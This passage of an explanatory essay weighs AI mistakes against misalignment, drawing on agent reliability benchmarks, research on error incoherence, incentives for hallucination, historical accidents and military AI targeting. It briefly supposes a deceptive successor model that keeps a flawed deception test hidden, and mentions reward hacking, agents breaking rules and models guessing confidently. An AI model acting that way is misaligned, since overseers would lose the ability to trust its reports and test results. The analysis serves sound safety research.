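A language model judges whether the agent broke a rule, such as charging the right amount. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a moderate one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4 per cent of cases, with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96. An agent that broke rules in 15 per cent of cases, but only in minor ways, would get the same score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

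### Fewer violations, but little gain in consistency

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Readers can use the dashboard's scores, averaged over both benchmarks, to compare the three least accurate agents with the three most accurate.

| | Three least accurate agents | Three most accurate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 24% | 79% |
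| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Predictability | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Overall reliability (average of the three scores above) | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Cases with a rule violation | 21% | 3% |
| Average severity of a violation | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The last two rows matter most for harmful mistakes, and they support the DeepMind premise better than the study's headline suggests. The more accurate agents broke rules about a sixth as often. Their violations were only slightly less severe, though this comparison rests on few cases. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Capability seems to have reduced harmful errors per task much more than the harm from each error.

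The gain in consistency was much smaller. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to attempt a task. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, that model completed 62.8 per cent of GAIA tasks and scored 0.79 for reliability. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists another agent that completed only 25.7 per cent but scored 0.82, mainly because it succeeded and failed on the same tasks each time. Most people would still prefer GPT-5.5, but they would find it harder to work out which tasks not to give it.

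Most agents coped well with server errors and changed data formats but had more trouble with rephrased requests, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". An operator who tests the grid agent with one wording therefore can't assume it will respond the same way to another.

Agents remained poor at recognising their own failures. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The most accurate agent on GAIA succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time and scored 0.80. It would have scored 0.84 if it had reported 79 per cent confidence on every task. Its confidence also barely distinguished successes from failures. It was higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

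### How far the Princeton results reach

The two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and Rabanser and colleagues used only one set of supporting software for each. Some agents could find the GAIA answers in a file or on public websites, so the researchers blocked access to both for the final version. In late November 2026 the dashboard still had no models newer than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it can't show whether the autumn's leading models are more reliable.

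Newer models still often fail on long professional tasks. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 such tasks, the top agent, which uses Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9 per cent. Its average score is 77.4 per cent, so it partly completes many of the tasks it fails. These scores don't measure how many of the failures would hurt anyone.

In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan set out how they might be wrong about reliability. They chose the metrics before running the experiments so that the results couldn't influence the choice, but accept that it is partly subjective. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. But they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the last, so going from 99 to 99.9 per cent would take about as much work as going from 90 to 99.

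Very high accuracy could also make the other measures unnecessary, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues think this would take a success rate between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent for high-stakes work without supervision, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. But an agent wouldn't need that rate if other safeguards caught most of its failures.

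### Consistent and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether a model's failures are consistent or random. They did the work in a research programme run by Anthropic. Statisticians divide average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error incoherence as variance divided by error, so it runs from 0, when every error is the same, to 1, when the errors cancel out on average.

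Suppose the right setting for a power line is 800 amperes, and three agents each choose a setting many times.

| Settings the agent chooses | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 820 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 780 half the time, 820 half the time | 0 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| 810 half the time, 830 half the time | 400 | 100 | 500 | 0.2 |

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all current in summer 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired software, and answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being switched off. For the multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. For software, they recorded which automated tests each repair passed. They usually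 collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task.

The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors varied from one attempt to the next. Harder questions usually need longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more incoherent. Raising a model's reasoning setting slightly reduced incoherence in most cases, but by much less than incoherence rose when a model happened to reason for longer than usual.

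Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. When these models were made larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, as if they learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it reliably.

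Combining several independent attempts reduces random errors. Averaging four settings from the second agent in the table would reduce its variance from 400 to 100, while averaging four from the first agent would still give 820. With o4-mini, combining up to 32 answers reduced variance roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. This method is much less useful for actions that can't be reversed, such as switching off a hospital's power, because the first attempt takes effect before it can be combined with others.

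Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

### Objections to the industrial-accident prediction

Error incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose an old model has a bias² of 5 and a variance of 5, and a new one has a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.9. Incoherence rises from 50 to 90 per cent, but the new model has less than a fifth as much random error. The study therefore doesn't show that more capable models make more mistakes.

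The word "incoherent" also suggests more than the measure captures. A model that answers "A" to every question makes perfectly consistent errors, though it pursues no goal. A good poker player varies its play to be unpredictable, and this measure could count much of that variation as noise. A system could carry out a plan differently from run to run and still be effective enough to do serious damage.

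Long reasoning may not cause the extra randomness, either. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for how difficult the question is, but a short argument may be able to support only one answer to that question, while long arguments can support several. Longer attempts would then produce more varied errors because of the question, not because longer reasoning made the model more random. The correlation between length and randomness would still help people decide which answers to check.

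It is hardest to generalize from test questions to a system with a harmful goal of its own. A consistent harmful goal would cause bias only on tasks where it affected the answer. A deceptive model might answer science questions as well as it could, and its errors there would look as random as an honest model's. In the experiment with small models, the smallest ones were biased because they lacked ability, so the decline in that bias is weak evidence about whether larger models would acquire the right goals.

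The scattered failures found on hard tasks are still some evidence against the usual fear about misalignment, which is that models will become very good at pursuing goals before they acquire the right ones. If that happened, we would expect their failures to be consistent, like those of a skilled driver heading for the wrong city. The results are only weak evidence about systems far more capable than those of 2025.

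The division into bias and variance also doesn't match the division between misalignment and mistakes. If nobody connects the grid agent to the repair schedule, the agent may overload the damaged line in the same way on every run. That error is all bias, but it is clearly a mistake. An agent that learned in training to ignore some instructions might do so on only one run in ten, and that misalignment would add variance. Hägele and colleagues measured how repeatable errors are, so their results can't show what share of harmful failures will be mistakes.

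Hägele and colleagues' own main lesson is that if capable models are unlikely to pursue stable goals that nobody trained for, the goals that developers do train for matter relatively more. A developer who rewards the wrong behaviour may get it consistently. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking and badly specified goals, which Shah and colleagues would mostly class as misalignment. Hägele and colleagues also suggest in their ethics statement paying more attention to unpredictable accidents, but they don't argue anywhere in the paper for ranking mistakes above misalignment.

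### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that common scoring rules reward models for guessing when they don't know a fact. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. A developer who trains or selects models for high scores will therefore favour the ones that guess.

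A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs w points, the expected score of a guess is

p − (1 − p) × w

The expected score from answering is above zero only if p, the probability of being right, is greater than w/(1 + w), where w is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent confident, and with a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90 per cent. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating such thresholds in the instructions of the main benchmarks, because a separate test for invented facts would do little if the other tests still rewarded guessing.

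The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this behaviour with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guesses, out of those it fails to answer correctly. The autumn figures come from two of the firm's 2026 reports, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The earlier figures come from *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, a newsletter article by karozieminski that quotes the firm's results.

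| Company | Earlier model | Rate | Autumn 2026 model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 86% | GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, guessed on only 4 per cent. The settings may differ between the earlier and later tests, so small changes mean little, but the autumn models' rates of guessing differ by a factor of almost 15. Models with strong general ability can therefore guess at very different rates. Google's results suggest that a developer can reduce guessing sharply while remaining among the leaders.

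A model that knows more can still make more false statements if it guesses more often when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the other 400, giving 236 false answers. A second model answers only 500 correctly but guesses wrongly on 4 per cent of the other 500, giving 20. For someone looking up drug doses, the second model may be much safer, even though it leaves 480 questions unanswered. A hallucination rate has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

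GPT-5.5 did badly on AA-Omniscience but had the second-best predictability score of the 15 agents in the Princeton study. The contrast may be due to the different tasks, or to how the models were prompted. The Princeton researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after it had finished, whereas on AA-Omniscience a model has to decline to answer without being asked how confident it is. Some models may be able to give useful confidence ratings when asked, yet still answer questions they would rate as doubtful. If so, a company could reduce errors by asking for a confidence rating and sending doubtful cases to a person, without waiting for a more capable model.

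### When the missing fact is outside the model

Better training can give a model more general knowledge, but the grid agent can't learn from it which line is due for repair next week. Greater capability helps only if the agent notices that it lacks this information and then looks it up or asks. In the experiment on permission checks, adding one sentence about the permitted scope helped more than using a stronger model.

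A benchmark called CAR-bench gives some evidence on whether agents can handle unclear requests. Besides ordinary tasks, it has "disambiguation" tasks, where the agent has to settle what an ambiguous request means. An agent passes a task only if it succeeds on all three runs. These are some of the organisers' own results on CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*:

| Model | Ordinary tasks passed | Disambiguation tasks passed |
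|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 46% |

More capable models did better on both ordinary and ambiguous tasks, but even Claude Opus 4.6 failed more than half of the ambiguous ones. From Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, failures fell by almost half on ordinary tasks and by about a fifth on ambiguous tasks. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and a failure on these tasks may be harmless.

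People who receive too many questions stop reading them, as the testers did with Claude Code's approval requests. Suppose interrupting the grid operator costs $5 of working time and burning out a line costs $1 million. If the operator's answer would prevent the damage, the agent should ask whenever the chance that the line has an unreported fault is above 1 in 200,000. A capable agent can easily do that calculation, but it also needs a reasonable estimate of the chance of a fault. It can't get one from the line's rated current or last year's successful commands. It might get one from the date of the last inspection, if it has access to the records and checks them.

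## When a mistake could cause severe harm

Shah and colleagues rate the danger as low partly because they believe safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. Airlines provide the best evidence for this. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights during 2025. Eight of them were fatal, killing 394 people on board. Fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016 to one per 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025, according to Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*. At the recent rate, someone who took one flight a day would fly for about 15,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

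Aviation also supports ranking deliberate harm above mistakes. The deadliest airline accident, a collision between two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. On 11 September 2001 hijackers used four airliners to kill nearly 3,000. The argument is about the largest harms, and mistakes can still outnumber attacks when all incidents are counted. Williams and Yampolskiy's *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) found some malicious intent in only eight of the 92 cases then in the AI Incident Database, but nearly all of the harms in those 92 cases were small.

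### Accidents near the threshold

Most single mistakes in aviation can harm at most the few hundred people on an airliner, but mistakes in other industries can harm far more. In December 1984 water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and about 40 tonnes of poisonous gas drifted over the city. The official death toll is about 3,800, and many estimates are several times higher. The plant had three safeguards against such a leak, but managers had switched off the refrigeration, the flare tower was out of service and the gas scrubber could not handle that much gas. The plant's parent company, Union Carbide, maintains that a worker let the water in deliberately.

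At Chernobyl in April 1986, operators disabled several protective systems to carry out a safety test. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods briefly increased the reactor's power instead of reducing it. The designers knew about the flaw but had not made the danger clear to the operators, so the disaster resulted partly from missing information. About 30 people died within months. A group of United Nations agencies later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people.

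The 1977 influenza pandemic is less familiar but may have killed more people than either. The strain was almost identical to one from the 1950s, so many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial.

| Event | Harm | Above California's figures? | Above OpenAI's figures? | Severe under DeepMind's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenerife, 1977 | 583 deaths | Yes | No | Probably not |
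| Influenza, 1977 (cause disputed) | Roughly 700,000 deaths | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Thousands of deaths | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Up to 4,000 eventual deaths, and hundreds of billions of dollars in costs | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Nuclear war by accident | None so far | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The claim about human mistakes is hard to defend wherever society sets the threshold for severe harm. If Bhopal and Chernobyl count, there have been at least two such accidents in the 81 years since 1945, or about one every 40 years. That rate gives a 22 per cent chance of at least one per decade, which is not extremely unlikely.

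Human mistakes have never caused harm on the scale of a nuclear war, but the record is too short to prove much. Eighty-one years without an accidental nuclear war rule out only annual probabilities above 3.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence (by the 3/n bound). At 3.7 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such war in a century would be about 98 per cent. The record is also subject to a selection effect, because if an accidental war had killed nearly everyone, few people would be left to study it.

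Wars and massacres killed far more people in the twentieth century than accidents did, even if the 1977 influenza pandemic counts as an accident. This is reasonable evidence that mistakes are less dangerous than malice, but the human record is weak evidence that catastrophic mistakes are extremely unlikely.

### The false alarm of 1983

Near misses add information that a clean record lacks. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported them as a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing.

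Probability also supported his judgment that the alarm was false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system gives one false alarm every ten years and detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and that the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 per year. In an average year there are 0.1 false alarms and 0.00099 true ones, so about 99 alarms in 100 are false. An officer or AI system that looked only at the 99 per cent detection rate could easily conclude that 99 alarms in 100 are real.

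Nobody knows how close the 1983 alarm came to causing a war, since Petrov's superiors might also have doubted it. But a dangerous system can avoid disaster by luck, so the lack of a war doesn't prove that the system was safe. If there had been five alarms, each with a 1 in 20 chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war would still have been 77 per cent.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

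The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems, such as nuclear reactors, will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in complex ways that operators can't foresee, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a cancelled lecture doesn't stop the others. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple enough for a supervisor to see what has jammed.

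Reorganising such a system reduces one problem but worsens the other. Williams and Yampolskiy summarise the theory as saying that giving local teams more freedom loosens the coupling but makes the whole system more complex, while central control does the opposite.

A rival school, the high-reliability theorists, studied organisations that by Perrow's account should have had frequent disasters but didn't, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that these organisations put safety first, trained constantly, built in redundancy and encouraged staff to speak up about problems. People on the spot could make decisions, while a strong common culture kept their goals the same.

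Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy describe, reconcile the two theories by considering time. An accident may be inevitable in principle but take so long to happen that the system is retired first. Meanwhile, a good safety record makes people complacent, and their daily practice drifts from the written rules. This "practical drift" does little harm until an emergency requires everyone to work closely together again. The term comes from the organisational researcher Scott Snook, who studied how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people.

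The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). None of the weapons has ever detonated by accident, which seems to support the high-reliability school, but Sagan searched the archives for near misses and found many more than he had expected. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, a wiring error caused the alarm to signal pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

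Sagan concluded that normal-accident theory explained the history better, partly because organisations often hid their near misses or blamed individuals instead of learning from them. The same evidence can be read more reassuringly, because some safeguard stopped every one of these incidents before a nuclear explosion. Sagan's cases are evidence that the safety margin was thinner than the official record suggested, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would fail.

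AI could make the accidents Perrow describes more or less likely. An agent that notices a fault early gives people more time to respond. But Williams and Yampolskiy expect that giving AI a larger role will make systems harder for their operators to understand, and agents that act in milliseconds remove slack. The grid agent would have both kinds of effect, since it could balance the load better than a person but would react to neighbouring agents faster than anyone could follow.

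### Errors unlike human ones

Even a perfect human safety record would apply to AI only if the safeguards behind it also catch AI errors. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, doubt that all of them do. People developed these safeguards for human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because attention fades, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation because a tired surgeon may leave one inside the patient.

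Human errors tend to cluster by subject. Somebody who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to being bad at calculus, so a supervisor can give that person different work. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors are spread much more evenly across subjects, and that models state wrong answers as confidently as right ones. A model that analyses a company's profits well may suddenly make a basic mistake about what money is.

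A safeguard that relies on warning signs can miss an AI system's mistakes if they occur in different situations from people's. A hospital may let a junior doctor prescribe common drugs alone but require a second signature for unusual ones, because juniors make more errors with unusual drugs. If an AI system is equally likely to get the dose of a common drug wrong, the same rule would leave those errors unchecked.

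Schneier and Sanders give examples, not measurements, and later evidence supports only part of their case. AI failures do cluster to some extent, since repeated runs of the same METR task usually have the same outcome. There is better evidence for their claim that AI systems are confident when they shouldn't be. In the Princeton study, the most accurate agent's confidence barely distinguished its successes from its failures on one of the two benchmarks.

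People share some of AI's weaknesses. The wording of a question changes the answers of both, as survey researchers know, and both tend to settle on the first familiar answer. Organisations can check an AI by asking it the same question dozens of times in slightly different words and comparing the answers, which no employee would tolerate. They will therefore need to review their safeguards one by one to see which ones work for AI. Some, such as a limit on the current in a power line, work whether a person or an AI makes the mistake, but others, such as a rule that staff must rest after eight hours, don't help with software.

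### The same error everywhere at once

A thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas people who do the same job make different mistakes on different days. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) lists such shared mistakes among the factors that could make AI accidents severe, along with systems that operate too fast for people to intervene.

Suppose a rare fault appears on 1,000 power grids at once, and each grid's operator has a 1 per cent chance of mishandling it. If 1,000 people run the grids and err independently, about ten grids will fail, and there is practically no chance that 100 will. If copies of one AI agent run them and all react in the same way, there is a 99 per cent chance that no grid fails and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do.

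| Who runs the grids | Average number of failures | Chance of at least 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people who err independently | 10 | Practically zero |
| 1,000 identical copies of one agent | 10 | 1% |

The average is the same, so comparing error rates would show no difference between the people and the agent, even though only the agent could cause a national disaster. The example exaggerates the difference, because copies of a model see different data and their answers vary from run to run, while human operators may share a bad manual. Using models from different companies would help less than it seems, since their errors are correlated too.

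Mistakes are more dangerous when software acts faster than people can respond. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes while staff tried to work out what was wrong. Arnold and Toner imagine a similar failure on a power grid. An engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed, and software that reads the feed shuts down several large power plants within seconds, before anyone can correct the data. Engineers can protect against such errors with limits, such as a rule that no program may shut down more than one plant an hour. These limits must be automatic because a person would notice the error too late.

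### When a defence causes the harm

The largest recent example of a replicated error came from CrowdStrike's security software, which watches computers for signs of attack, and did not involve an AI mistake. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a faulty file of detection data to its customers' Windows computers. The file relied on 21 pieces of input, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it accessed memory it should not have touched and crashed the whole computer. A separate program meant to check such files also had a fault and let this one through.

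CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. That is well above the $1 billion threshold in California's law but a small fraction of OpenAI's.

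If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of its customers' machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company already released new versions of its main program in stages, but it sent detection data to everyone at once because attackers change their methods quickly. The software also ran with deep access to the operating system, partly so that an attacker couldn't switch it off. Both choices were reasonable defences against attackers, but they made an accidental error much more harmful.

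The outage is a counterexample to Shah and colleagues' claim that defences against adversaries should be enough to prevent harm from mistakes. Whether the claim holds depends on how the defence works.

| Defence | How it works against an attacker | Would it stop an honest mistake by an agent with access? |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Keeps outsiders out | No |
| Limit on payments or electrical current | Caps the damage from one command | Yes, if the command exceeds the limit |
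| Approval by a second person | Means that an attacker needs an accomplice | Only if the second person knows or notices something the agent missed |
| Backup stored offline | Lets the owner recover after sabotage | Yes for data, but not for equipment |
| Checking DNA orders against known pathogens | Exposes an order for a dangerous organism | No, if the danger is new |
| Readiness to retaliate | Deters an attack | No, and it can turn a false alarm into a war |

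Defences that limit what anyone can do generally cover mistakes as well as attacks, but those that identify bad people don't cover mistakes, because the agent making them isn't a bad person. Defences that react quickly and forcefully to a suspected attack can create new dangers, as the sabotage alarm did in 1962. The claim is therefore roughly right for banks, which rely heavily on limits and on records that staff can reverse, and least reliable for armed forces, which rely on rapid response.

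### Discoveries that nobody can test safely

Shah and colleagues name scientific research as one of two settings where severe harm from mistakes seems most plausible. An AI system might develop a technology without realising that it would cause severe harm. Their example is "mirror life", which an AI system might have developed without understanding the danger if scientists had not already warned of it.

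Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Scientists have made some mirror proteins, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Making a whole mirror cell might have seemed a natural next step.

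In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror cells, published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and other predators might be unable to digest it. It could still grow, because some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought that creating a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and they recommended that nobody create one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

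Testing can't provide that evidence, because any test with a living mirror bacterium would create the hazard. If one cell escaped and its descendants doubled once a day, there would be about a trillion after 40 days. Staged release fails too, because it limits harm by limiting the number of uses, and a self-replicating organism can spread after a single use. Researchers instead have to reason about the danger beforehand, as physicists did before the first nuclear explosion, and confine their experiments to parts that can't reproduce.

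Even careful testers may miss a harm they didn't think of. Around 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley promoted chlorofluorocarbons as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in refrigerators, and inhaled one in public to demonstrate its safety. The gas was neither toxic nor flammable, but in 1974 other chemists realised that such gases could destroy the ozone layer. That damage took decades and involved many companies, so it would now count as a structural risk, but the original error was Midgley's failure to consider the upper atmosphere.

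AI could increase the number of such discoveries and also make their dangers easier to foresee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one discovery in 100,000 is catastrophic in a way its discoverer doesn't foresee. At 1,000 discoveries a year, the annual chance of at least one such catastrophe is 1 per cent. If AI increases the pace to 100,000 a year, the chance rises to 63 per cent. If AI also recognises nine in ten of these dangers in advance, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, still ten times the original figure.

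More capable AI systems would probably recognise more of the dangers, as Shah and colleagues expect. But a company can't measure how well a system foresees dangers that nobody has yet recognised. It could test the system on historical cases such as chlorofluorocarbons, though a system that has read about the ozone layer would pass without any foresight. Laboratories also have to make what an AI system designs, so they can ask for an independent review first. That protection will weaken if they automate this step too.

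### Military use and the strike on Minab

Shah and colleagues also name military applications, where the stakes are extreme and competitive pressure is strong because an enemy can exploit delays. If a mobile missile launcher moves every 40 minutes and a proper check takes an hour, a commander who insists on the check will be too late to hit it. Arnold and Toner quote Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, who asked how America would respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, even bad ones.

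The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military relied on an AI program called the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At that rate, ten teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes to review each target, though planners had presumably prepared many of the targets earlier.

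One of the strikes that day hit a girls' school in the city of Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. The site had once been military. Satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to American press reports relayed in CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data.

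It is unclear whether this was an AI mistake. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was more likely. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Reports differ on what the AI did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

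The case is better evidence about the safeguards. Like the grid agent's missing maintenance record, the analyst's note contained a fact that somebody knew but that never reached the people and software that needed it. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Competition can't fully explain this, because a school is a fixed site that planners could have checked at any time in the preceding years.

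The US military has also been slow to learn from the error. By July, its leaders had not ordered a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. Shah and colleagues expect risks from mistakes to stay low as long as people keep applying safety engineering, but at Minab a wealthy and experienced organisation let verification and incident review lapse under pressure.

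Evidence from earlier uses of Maven is weaker. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined American strikes in Somalia and found no sign that AI targeting had reduced harm to civilians. Strikes and civilian deaths both rose after Maven arrived, but Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes that policy changes also contributed. Comparing the periods before and after Maven's arrival can't separate its effect from that of the policy changes.

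People make such errors without AI too. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the main danger is a failure to check results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. He also said that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools that help prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

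None of these cases caused severe harm. A military mistake could do so if the other side responded to it. Arnold and Toner describe a fictional scenario in which an American missile defence system mistakes a glare on the horizon for enemy missiles and fires interceptors. China's radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders order a retaliatory strike. The glare alone would harm nobody. The catastrophe happens because both countries are ready to answer an attack within minutes, which is a defence against adversaries.

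### AI systems that build their successors

Besides research and war, a third setting where a mistake could cause severe harm is AI development itself. An AI system that does safety research, or helps train the next model, could make an honest mistake that produces a misaligned successor. This is an inference, and no documented disaster supports it. Christiano noted in 2018 that a well-meaning system might build an unaligned one. The possibility is more relevant given the DeepMind plan, in which Shah and colleagues expect that AI may have to take on more safety work if progress speeds up.

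Suppose a company asks a model to write the program that tests its successor for deception. The model does its best, but the program contains a bug that skips every conversation in which the successor mentions being tested, which is where deception is most likely. The successor passes, and the company gives it wider access.

An ordinary mistake eventually causes visible damage, such as a burnt-out line, which engineers can trace. This mistake would instead produce a reassuring test result. If the successor were deceptive, it would also have a reason to keep the bug hidden. If the same model had written the company's other tests, they might all share the fault. Even a small chance of such an error adds up over many generations of models. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of introducing one, and nobody ever found them, the chance of at least one in ten generations would be about 10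 per cent.

The best objection is that defences against misalignment should work however the misalignment arose, and this is largely right. A company that limits its models' access and monitors their actions doesn't need to know whether a bug or a bad reward caused the problem, so work on misalignment also reduces the risk from mistakes. The objection fails if the mistake is in the defences themselves. Companies can guard against that with ordinary engineering. They can have people or a different model write some of the tests separately, and plant a known fault in a small model to see whether the tests find it. These measures cost little compared with training a leading model.

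### Keeping AI out

Shah and colleagues suggest banning AI from settings with extreme stakes. They give the example of a November 2024 meeting in Lima, where Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The statement is a useful norm, but it is not a treaty and includes no inspections. Neither country can see inside the other's command software. The statement also covers only the final decision. In 1983 a human made that decision, and the danger came from the machine that informed him. A president with six minutes to act on an AI system's warning would formally be in control, but would have little besides the warning to go on. Witnesses raised a similar concern about AI-enabled military decisions in general when they told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military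 targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

| Setting | Who could enforce a ban | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
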